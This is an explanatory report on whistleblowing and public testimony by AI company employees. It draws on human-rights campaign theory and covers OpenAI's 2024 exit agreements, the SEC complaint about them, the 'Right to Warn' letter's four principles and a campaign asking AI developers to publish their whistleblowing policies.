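# Whistleblowing and public testimony by AI company employees: credibility, protection and political effect

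## What testimony does for a campaign, and what AI insiders can testify to

Since 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have warned the public and legislators about these frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some signed open letters, such as the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. Others resigned and explained why, filed complaints with regulators or testified before legislators. Their concerns range from contracts that forbade them to criticise their employer to the risk that the technology could lead to catastrophe. Campaigners for AI regulation cite these accounts much as human rights organisations cite the testimony of torture survivors.

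An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of an AI developer who speaks from knowledge gained in the job. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator, a legislator or the company's own board. An engineer who quits and tells an interviewer that AI worries her is an insider but hardly a whistleblower. Legal definitions are narrower still, since each statute lists who may speak, about what and to whom. Some researchers use "whistleblower" more loosely. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) samples 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, none of them from an AI company. At least 27 were insiders, but the sample also includes Erin Brockovich, who exposed a utility's water pollution while working for a law firm.

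### Facts and stories

*Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, gives the best-known account of how campaigns use witnesses. It studies international campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. Activists seldom have money, votes or force to bargain with, but they do have information. Keck and Sikkink use the term "information politics" for producing credible facts and testimony quickly and getting them to people who can act. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) point out that scholars in this field also see advocacy groups as shrewd interest groups that seek resources and conduct public relations. On this view, campaigns choose their witnesses partly for effect.

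Facts and testimony help a campaign in different ways. Mortality rates can establish that a problem is real and how large it is, but they lead few people to act. A mother's story moves people, but an opponent can dismiss it as an exception or a lie. Keck and Sikkink's example is the 1970s campaign against the marketing of infant formula in poor countries. Public health studies had linked bottle feeding in bad conditions to malnutrition and infant deaths. The British charity War on Want turned the research into a pamphlet called *The Baby Killer*, and a Swiss group published a translation, accusing Nestlé by name in the title. The campaign needed the studies to support its accusation, and it needed the accusation to bring the studies to people who didn't read the journals.

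Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns do best when vulnerable people suffer bodily harm and a short, clear causal chain links the harm to someone who chose to act. The formula campaign fit this pattern because companies promoted formula, mothers mixed it with dirty water, and babies died. Poverty kills far more infants, but no particular person chooses to cause it, so a campaign against it has no one to confront.

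They also set out stages by which a campaign gains influence. Argentina, where a military junta seized power in 1976 and made thousands of people "disappear", illustrates all five:

1. The issue reaches the agenda. Relatives and exiles told their stories abroad, and Amnesty International sent a mission in 1976 and published its findings, with names, the next year.
2. Governments or companies change their stated positions. The Carter administration, in office from January 1977, openly condemned the junta's abuses.
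3. Institutions change their procedures. In 1980 the United Nations set up a working group to take up individual disappearances.
4. Policy changes. The US Congress cut off military aid to Argentina in 1978.
5. Behaviour changes. By 1979 the number of new disappearances had dropped to a fraction of the 1976 level.

The dates do not match the order of the stages exactly, and the drop has another possible explanation, since the junta had by then destroyed most of its armed opposition. Keck and Sikkink still had a reason to speak of stages, because once a government has made a public commitment, critics can pressure it more easily by holding it to that commitment. Critics can do the same with a company that has published a safety policy.

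### Victim, participant, expert

Three kinds of witness appear in such campaigns: victims, who suffered the harm; participants, who caused it or helped cause it and then reveal it; and experts, who neither suffered nor caused it but have the training to assess it. Audiences believe each kind for different reasons, and opponents attack each in different ways.

The participant is the least familiar of these witnesses, and Adolfo Scilingo's confession shows what one can add. Scilingo was a retired Argentine naval officer who had run the motor pool at the Navy School of Mechanics in Buenos Aires, a secret prison under the junta. When he approached the journalist Horacio Verbitsky in the subway and said he needed to talk about the school, Verbitsky took him for a former prisoner. Verbitsky published his account in March 1995. Scilingo said the navy had drugged between 1,500 and 2,000 detainees,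 stripped them and thrown them alive from aircraft into the Atlantic. He said he had been on two of the flights himself, and he accepted responsibility for 30 deaths.

Hardly any of this was new. *Confessions of Torturers* (Payne, 1999) notes that an official report, academic studies and many survivors had already documented the torture, and that one official account mentioned the flights. Salon (1996) reported that Verbitsky had heard the story many times, but only from victims. In Payne's reading, the country was shocked that an officer had broken the military's silence by confessing his own crimes. Human Rights Watch's *1995* records that a few months earlier another naval officer had told a Senate committee that torture at the school was routine, but had maintained his own innocence.

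Within days of the first reports, 200 to 300 people gathered outside the presidential palace to demand an account of the missing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Confession Reopens Wounds of Argentina's 'Dirty War'* (1995). On 24 April an army sergeant described similar flights from an army base. The next day the army's commander, General Martín Balza, acknowledged on television for the first time that the army had committed systematic abuses. President Carlos Menem, by contrast, called Scilingo a crook and, as Payne recounts, used a 1991 fraud conviction to strip him of his military status and jail him, which also warned other officers that they could be punished for confessing.

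But Scilingo was a flawed witness. Human Rights Watch describes several of the officers who spoke out in those months as angry over blocked promotions, and amnesty laws shielded them from prosecution. Payne adds that even remorseful confessors protect themselves by leaving out details, pleading orders from above and presenting themselves as victims of the same system. In January 2005, on trial in Spain, Scilingo retracted his confession. JURIST's *Former Argentine officer testifies that prior confession was false* (2005) reports that he told the court he had invented the story to provoke an investigation. The court still convicted him of crimes against humanity that April. His retraction did little damage to the historical record because the evidence for the flights had never rested on him alone, which is a strong reason to pair testimony with documents.

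In her later book *Unsettling Accounts*, Payne argues that perpetrators' confessions start fights over what happened and what it meant rather than settling the past, and she thinks those fights are healthy for a democracy. Who welcomes a confession depends on the moment, and even allies may find it inconvenient. Her chapter *Left Unsettled* follows former left-wing guerrillas in Argentina who admitted their side's violence. People in the human rights community tried to silence them because they feared that the political right would exploit their words.

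### Where an AI employee fits

The AI employee most resembles the expert. Researchers at a frontier developer know better than almost anyone outside the companies how engineers train, test and guard these systems. But they lack the expert's independence. The companies they accuse have paid them well, often partly in shares, and some have moved to rival firms or campaign groups with interests of their own.

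They also resemble the participant, because many of them helped to build what they now call dangerous. Like Scilingo, they draw attention because they come from the side that was supposed to keep quiet. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had been complicit in the wrongdoing, so compromised witnesses are not unusual. But AI researchers who resign are seldom confessing to a crime, because their work was usually legal and the harm they fear has mostly not happened.

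Money can strengthen or weaken a witness's credibility. Someone who gives up a high salary or puts shares at risk in order to speak has earned a hearing, but a sceptic can answer that the witness took the money for years and objected only afterwards. A warning can also serve the employer's interest, because investors who are told that a product is dangerously powerful may notice only the claim that it is powerful.

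Insiders are least like the victim. Some have lost jobs or income after speaking, but that harm came from speaking rather than from what they spoke about. Other people fill the victim's role in the debate over AI, including bereaved parents who have testified about chatbots and their children's deaths. For the larger dangers that insiders describe, there is no victim to call, so Keck and Sikkink's short causal chain is incomplete. An insider can name a company, an executive and a decision, but many steps that nobody has yet seen lie between that decision and a future catastrophe.

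This sets AI insiders apart from most documented whistleblowers. In 80% of Beri and Baker's cases, the wrongdoing was under way when the whistleblower reported it, and at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew its general scope and nature. The closest match is the fifth of cases that concerned safety violations, because a company can break a safety rule before anyone gets hurt. This suggests that AI insiders' testimony is strongest when they report that a company skipped a test or ignored its own policy, since that has already happened. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may pose a clear risk without violating any existing law.

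### Observation, judgement, forecast

What insiders say falls into three kinds of claim, and much of the confusion about their credibility comes from mixing them up.

An observation is something the person saw, heard or read on the job, such as "The company released the model before the safety team had finished its tests." Emails, test logs or a colleague can confirm or refute it.

A judgement is the person's assessment of what he or she observed, such as "Those tests were too thin to justify the release." It draws on expertise, and another expert with the same facts might disagree without either of them lying.

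A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "If companies go on like this, an AI system will cause a mass-casualty disaster within ten years." No document can settle it today, and an insider's access helps much less with it. Someone who knows how a laboratory tests its models knows something about where the technology is heading, but the forecast also depends on rival companies, governments, future research and luck, which the insider may be no better at predicting than anyone else.

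In practice, insiders mix observations, judgements and forecasts. A researcher who says "they are racing ahead and it will end badly" has given a judgement and a forecast without the observations that should support them. Listeners can easily give such a forecast credibility that only those observations could justify. When an insider does include a sound observation, listeners can just as easily dismiss it because the forecast attached to it sounds far-fetched. A company can also exploit the confusion by disputing the forecast without addressing the observation.

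### Why outsiders need them

Outsiders can buy most consumer products and take them apart, but they can examine a frontier model only in part. Researchers can put questions to a released model and, for some models, download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. They cannot question a model that the company uses only internally, see tests the company chose not to publish, or check how well it guards the weights against theft. According to the *California Report*, most of what the public knows about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, by choice, industry custom or legal requirement, and employees disclose the rest only in exceptional circumstances.

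Sonia Katyal's 2019 law review article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, names intellectual property as the most important reason to take whistleblowing seriously in AI, because trade secrecy law often hides the information a critic would need. Information can also fail to reach a company's own board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) looks back at the November 2023 clash between OpenAI's directors and its chief executive, and concludes that a gap between what managers know and what the board knows can have extreme consequences. If directors can lack information about their own company, a legislator has little chance of getting it without help.

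An insider can testify without leaking the company's technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a scheme in which governments would check one another's compliance with rules on AI, partly through employees who report violations. Under its proposed limits, employees could describe a suspected violation in general terms and tell inspectors where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code.

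Relying on insiders has drawbacks. Those who speak are not a random sample of the staff, and colleagues who stayed silent may have disagreed with them, or agreed but kept quiet out of loyalty or fear. An employee on one team may also know little about other teams. Published research on whistleblowers has a similar bias. Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of famous and mostly successful disclosures, so their figures leave out people whom nobody believed and people who never spoke.

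Every case therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the account is credible, and whether the evidence supports what the person observed or shows only that the person was sincere. The second is whether anything protects the speaker. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, meaning dismissal, threats or other harm in return for the disclosure. The third is whether the account changes anything, which can be judged using Keck and Sikkink's stages. A week of headlines puts an issue on the agenda, which is useful, but achieves much less than getting a company to run tests it would otherwise have skipped.

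## The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

In the spring of 2024 OpenAI lost much of the staff it had hired to keep future AI systems under control. Several belonged to Superalignment, a team that studied how people could control systems far more capable than themselves. Superalignment researcher William Saunders resigned in February and answered "no comment" when asked why. Daniel Kokotajlo had quit by 18 April. Pavel Izmailov left Superalignment, as did Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose dismissal is disputed.

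On 13 May OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that let ChatGPT hold a spoken conversation. Within days both leaders of its Superalignment team, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had resigned. Leike's whole message was "I resigned." Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November. His farewell message was friendly and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI.

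Leike gave his reasons that Friday, 17 May. Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that he feared OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI*, summarised a second complaint, that the company had given the Superalignment team far too few resources. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received that amount. The departures led to the end of the team, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

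Leike's complaint about the culture is a judgement, whereas his complaint about computing power is an observation that outsiders could not check without seeing internal records. Most of the others who left said nothing, and people speculated about a secret project or a delayed purge after the November boardroom fight. Piper found a simpler explanation for their silence in the exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

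### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, in the form of units in a holding company. The units vested over four years, a quarter on the first anniversary and the rest monthly. Technology workers generally regard vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. OpenAI was valued at about $80 billion at the time, so a few years' worth of units could be worth millions of dollars.

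The threat to that equity started in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Employees held their units through holding companies named Aestas. Section 7.5(c) gave a departing member 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". Otherwise, the member's units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero".

A release of claims is a promise not to sue over past events, and many employers ask for one, usually in return for severance pay. Section 7.5(c) requires a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The section does not mention criticism of the company, but this wording left OpenAI free to draft a much broader document.

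Vox published several versions of the exit papers. In one set, OpenAI (2024) first sent the employee a letter confirming the resignation, over the names of Diane Yoon, its vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, its general counsel. The letter told the employee to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep any vested units. The release itself was a separate document of 25 clauses, and these did most of the work:

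- **Clause 1** set out what the employee would receive. The only item was the equity that had already vested. OpenAI offered no severance pay or other new benefit in return for the signature.
- **Clause 14** barred the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. It contained no exception for true statements. It also covered the company's directors, officers and shareholders, and it had no end date, which is why Piper described the ban as lasting for life.
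- **Clause 10** required the employee to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but was liable if any of them talked.
- **Clause 12** repeated the duty to protect the company's confidential information, and defined that information broadly enough to include staffing, practices and "philosophies".
- **Clause 11** allowed OpenAI to recover the equity, along with damages and legal costs, from anyone who broke these promises.
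- **Clause 24** made the release void if the employee did not sign within seven days.

Under clause 11, a former employee who signed and kept the units could still lose them years later for giving a critical interview. Under clause 6, the employee also gave up existing legal claims, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation. Clause 20 sent disputes to private arbitration rather than open court.

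Because of the secrecy, employees still at OpenAI could not learn from former colleagues what they would face when they left themselves, and outsiders could easily take a former employee's silence as a sign that he or she had no complaint. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. The clause refers only to the agreement's "terms", so a lawyer might have argued that admitting it existed was allowed, but few people would risk millions of dollars to test that argument.

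Departing employees also had little time to find a lawyer. The holding company's agreement gave them 60 days, but the release lapsed after seven. In her second report, Vox's Piper quoted company emails to two employees who had asked for more time. The company told one that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". It told the other that not signing "could impact your equity", and that it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

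Most people signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel his units and instead told him he would be excluded from future tender offers. Private companies hold these sales occasionally so that staff can sell shares that have no public market. Section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement let the manager, an OpenAI company, decide who could take part. Units that cannot be sold are worth little in practice, so OpenAI could put much the same pressure on him without cancelling anything.

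The agreement also allowed the company to buy out a former member's interest for cash at fair market value whenever it chose (section 7.8), and to cancel the units of some members it had removed (section 7.5(d)). The power to cancel units applies only to removal on listed grounds, one of which is a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company. This is narrower than Vox's description, which covered any employee OpenAI dismissed. A critic could still reasonably worry about how OpenAI would interpret "materially adverse".

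### Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo was the first former employee to say publicly that he had refused to sign. He wrote that he had quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI, which exists to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses the term for systems that are generally smarter than humans.

He later valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, and it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures use the same valuation, the family would have had about $300,000 without the equity. He could have kept all of it by signing the agreement, which would have barred him from ever criticising OpenAI again. He declined, believing he was giving up the money, and Piper's first report also treated it as lost.

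Later in May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Kokotajlo therefore kept both his equity and his freedom to criticise the company. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had made as an employee, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but could not publish its secrets. The units also remained hard to turn into money, because he could sell them only when the company allowed it.

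He kept the money in the end, but he had been willing to give it up, since OpenAI had told him in writing that he would lose it if he refused. The 60 days had probably not run out when OpenAI withdrew the threat. His refusal shows that his fears were sincere, but it doesn't show that they were correct.

### What the company said it knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had "never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign the exit agreement. Her sources said this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

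On 18 May, just over a day after the report appeared, Altman confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He repeated that OpenAI had never used it and said the company was already changing the wording. He wrote of the threat, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

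In a second report, on 22 May, Piper compared these statements with the names and signatures on the documents. Kwon's name was on the letter telling employees to sign or lose their units. The release had a signature block for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, three times on its signature page. OpenAI was still using the restrictive wording in papers dated 29 April 2024, around the time that, by Kwon's account, his team had found the problem.

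Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. They make it hard to believe that nobody senior knew, because at least one executive had put his name to a plainly worded version of the threat. The evidence that Altman himself knew is weaker, since a chief executive may sign a long agreement drafted by lawyers without reading section 7.5(c). His signature does show that he was responsible for the text. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, and Kwon apologized without answering the question.

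The claim that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity may well be true, and nobody has shown otherwise. The threat to cancel equity could still deter people from speaking, because a person who signs and stays silent gives the company no reason to carry it out.

By the evening of 22 May, OpenAI had gone further than Altman's apology, promising to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed. It contacted former staff individually, and a handful publicly confirmed receiving the message. The only exception was for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Senior employees were the most likely to have negotiated such terms.

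Former employees told Piper that they were still nervous. OpenAI had given up one means of punishing critics, but the Aestas agreement contained several others. A spokesperson said that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price in tender offers "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. This answer covered people who joined a competitor, but not those OpenAI had threatened, namely people who had refused to sign or who criticised the company.

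### The complaint to the SEC

In June one or more anonymous whistleblowers reported the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. That same month current and former employees published the "Right to Warn" letter. On 1 July the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. Whistleblowers gave a copy of Kohn's letter to the office of Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had long worked on whistleblower law. His office shared it with reporters, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) first reported the story on 13 July.

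The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains, the rule forbids companies from impeding anyone who wants to tell the agency about possible securities violations. A company can break the rule through the wording of a contract it never enforces, and private companies are not exempt. Because the rule covers only reports about securities law, an employee who thought a model was unsafe would be protected only if the concern also involved a possible securities violation, such as the company misleading investors about the danger.

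*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), from Kohn's law firm, KKC, lists four violations. Each can be compared with the 2024 release, although the whistleblowers gave the SEC their own set of agreements, whose wording may differ.

| Allegation | Wording of the 2024 release |
|---|---|
| The non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. | Clause 14 does not mention the SEC. Clause 5 allows employees to give information to any federal agency. |
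| Employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. | Clause 12 requires written consent for any disclosure and does not exempt agencies. Clause 5 again points the other way. |
| Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law. | Clause 10 makes the terms secret for good, except where the law requires disclosure or protects it. |
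| Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. | Clause 5 waives any money from claims that an agency pursues on the employee's behalf. Clause 20 waives further recovery from OpenAI for taking part in an investigation. |

OpenAI's best defence is clause 5, under which nothing in the release prevents an employee from filing charges with a state or federal agency or giving it information. A careful lawyer would have found that sentence, but an employee reading about secrecy "now and forever" with a week to decide might have missed it. The complaint also concerned papers that employees signed on joining, such as the confidentiality agreement, and clause 5 may not have governed those.

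The fourth allegation fits the release best, since the employee did sign away money. OpenAI could still dispute this, because the SEC pays whistleblower awards from a public fund, not from the accused company's money. But the SEC had already penalised other firms, including the building-products distributor BlueLinx in 2016, for making departing staff waive such awards.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure term, make the company tell past and present employees about the violations and their right to report, fine it for each improper agreement, and direct it to correct its culture of secrecy. Kohn (2024) added in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his firm wanted an investigation of any misconduct that the agreements might have stopped employees from disclosing. Neither his statement nor the firm's press release identified any such misconduct.

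OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Correcting an agreement does not necessarily end an SEC case. In 2015 the agency sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording and contact the employees who had signed it.

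Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The Post could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and the agency did not comment. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so its silence in July 2024 did not indicate whether it was investigating.

Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records on 19 July and again on 29 July. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman with three questions to be answered by 15 August: whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many employees since 2023 had asked for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. The second question was useful because any records of such requests would show whether employees believed they needed OpenAI's permission and whether it had ever refused.

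### A claim that others could read

This is the best documented of the AI insider cases because the central claim concerned the wording of a document. Former employees said that OpenAI threatened to take their equity if they would not promise silence, and readers could check this against clauses 1, 11 and 14 of the release. Most of Piper's sources were anonymous, and some may have disliked Altman or held equity whose value depended on the outcome, but none of this changed the wording of the clauses. If Kokotajlo had withdrawn his account the next day, as Scilingo later withdrew his confession, the documents would still have supported the charge.

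OpenAI also could not easily deny that the provision existed, because it had drafted the exit papers and sent them to many people, any of whom could produce another copy. The company acknowledged the provision about a day after the first report and dropped the non-disparagement terms within a week.

The documents also helped OpenAI's side. They show that clause 5 permitted reports to government agencies, which the early coverage did not mention, and that Vox had described one of the powers over equity too broadly. With testimony alone, readers would have had to choose between the employees' version and the company's, but the documents let them correct both.

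The agreements show that OpenAI had bought silence from people who might know whether its models were dangerous or its safety work poor, but they don't establish whether either was true. The day before the Post reported the SEC complaint, it published an accusation that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. Employees said the company had failed its own testing protocol. OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners", but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Whistleblower Network News reports that five lawmakers led by Senator Brian Schatz wrote to Altman after both stories, asking about the employee agreements among other things. The accusation about testing was more serious for public safety than the complaint about the agreements, but readers had no test log to compare with the employees' account.

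## The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024

After OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in May 2024, confidentiality agreements still restricted what its former employees could publish. On 4 June, less than two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to loosen such agreements for information about risk.

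The signatories write that they believe in AI's potential benefits. They then list dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of autonomous AI systems, which they say could end in human extinction. AI companies, governments and other experts, they note, have acknowledged the same dangers. Their own argument is about who can warn the public:

1. AI companies hold private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the various risks are.
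2. The companies have only weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share it with civil society. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so the public cannot count on all of them to volunteer it.
3. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
4. Broad confidentiality agreements stop these employees from voicing concerns to anyone but the company, which may be the one failing to act.
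5. Ordinary whistleblower law does not solve the problem, because it protects people who report illegal activity, and no law yet regulates many of the risks.

The signatories do not accuse any company of a specific failure, such as skipping a test. Most of their claims concern contracts, incentives and law, which outsiders can check without access to a laboratory. They also reject the idea that companies can solve the problem by creating their own governance structures. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* pointed out that the committee included many of OpenAI's current board members.

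Even OpenAI's restrictive exit papers allowed reports to government agencies, so the claim that employees could speak only to their employer is overstated. But an agency can act only within its authority, and the SEC has none over model safety.

The point about illegality is stronger. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco who reported fraud in 2024 would therefore have been protected, but one who reported a dangerous but lawful product launch might not have been. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) likewise write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the risks the signatories feared "weren't illegal yet". California and the European Union have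 since passed laws that close part of this gap.

### Who signed

Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Five were current employees and eight had left. Seven signed by name and six anonymously.

| Status in June 2024 | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

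The former OpenAI employees who signed by name were Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, also signed by name. Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do so.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed stayed anonymous, which fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation. Two former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous. Readers could not check what jobs these six held or what they had seen. This matters much less than it would if the letter rested on their observations, because its argument is about contracts and law.

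Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Their support made it harder to dismiss the risks as the worry of a few unhappy employees, although it could not confirm anything about conditions inside OpenAI.

### The four principles

The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

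1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids "disparagement" or criticism of it over risk-related concerns. It will not retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. The company will facilitate a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with an appropriate independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
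3. The company will support a culture of open criticism. It will allow current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or such an independent organisation, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not punish anyone on its present or past staff for making confidential information about risks public once "other processes have failed".

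The first principle is a direct response to the exit agreements. Under the third, a former employee could tell a newspaper that a company's safety testing is inadequate, but could not disclose the company's methods. Only the fourth would require companies to tolerate the publication of confidential information, and it is the most disputed of the four.

The letter's signatories accept that people who report concerns should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They also accept that employees should first use an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, once an adequate one exists. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

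That last phrase can be read narrowly or broadly. Read narrowly, it lets employees voice their concerns publicly but requires them to keep confidential details to themselves until other routes have failed. Read broadly, it also lets them publish those details wherever no adequate process exists. OpenAI had an anonymous hotline by then, but reports went to the company's own staff, not to regulators or an independent body. On the broad reading, its employees could therefore have published confidential details about risks from the day the letter appeared.

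### Objections to the fourth principle

OpenAI has rejected this part of the signatories' request. In a January statement, it said that current and former employees may raise concerns, but that its confidentiality agreements still forbid them to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects (OpenAI, 2026). It justified the ban by saying that its technology is important to US national security. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have used the trade-secret argument to lobby against laws with whistleblower protections.

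The signatories answer that their third principle protects trade secrets and their fourth covers only information related to risk. These limits work for a memo in which an executive orders staff to skip a test, but less well for test results showing how a model can help someone make a biological weapon, since the same pages may contain evidence of danger, valuable research and instructions for an attacker. The second principle offers a better route than publication for such results, because a regulator or an independent expert could examine them in private. A company worried about leaks therefore has a reason to build the channel the signatories asked for.

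Another objection is that a right to warn could weaken trust among colleagues. Safety work depends on people writing down their doubts about a model, and they may write less if anyone in the discussion could later publish it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a report from December 2025, grants that executives have reason to fear that their companies will become unmanageable, or that staff will release secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The letter does not answer this directly, beyond requiring employees to try other processes first. Transformer's reporter, who worked on the Edward Snowden documents, says that in his experience whistleblowers usually approach the media as a last resort, after raising a concern internally more than once. His evidence is limited to people who eventually reached a journalist, but it suggests that most whistleblowers already follow the order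 the signatories propose.

The hardest objection to answer is that employees would decide for themselves when disclosure is justified. The letter does not define an "adequate" process or say when one has "failed". An employee who lost an argument about a product launch could decide that the process had failed because the company disagreed with her.

A law can set a test that does not depend on the employee's opinion alone. The European appendix to the policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January lists three situations in which EU law may protect a public disclosure:

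- The person first reported the matter internally or to an authority, and no appropriate action followed within the legal time limit.
- The person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- The person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation, or that someone may conceal or destroy the evidence.

A court can examine whether a belief was reasonable or whether a deadline had passed. OpenAI acknowledges these rules because it has to. They are narrower than the fourth principle because they apply only to reports about breaches of EU law, but they show that a company can operate where the law sometimes protects public disclosure.

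This dispute resurfaced in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites the dismissals as evidence against leaving oversight to the companies. Under the signatories' second principle, OpenAI would have had an approved way for employees to consult an independent organisation, and the two sides could at least have argued over whether the researchers had used it.

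### The campaign to publish the policies

The signatories asked for commitments, but outsiders cannot check commitments recorded only in a company's internal documents. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project founded in 2024, took up this problem. It is led by the former technology entrepreneurs Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl and hosted by a German whistleblower organisation. AIWI helps insiders find lawyers and runs Third Opinion, a service that lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Third Opinion resembles the independent organisation in the signatories' second principle, except that no company has to cooperate with it.

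On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill, with support from WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations. The campaign had more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. It targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. AIWI (2025) noted in its press release that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, after the scandal over its non-disparagement clauses.

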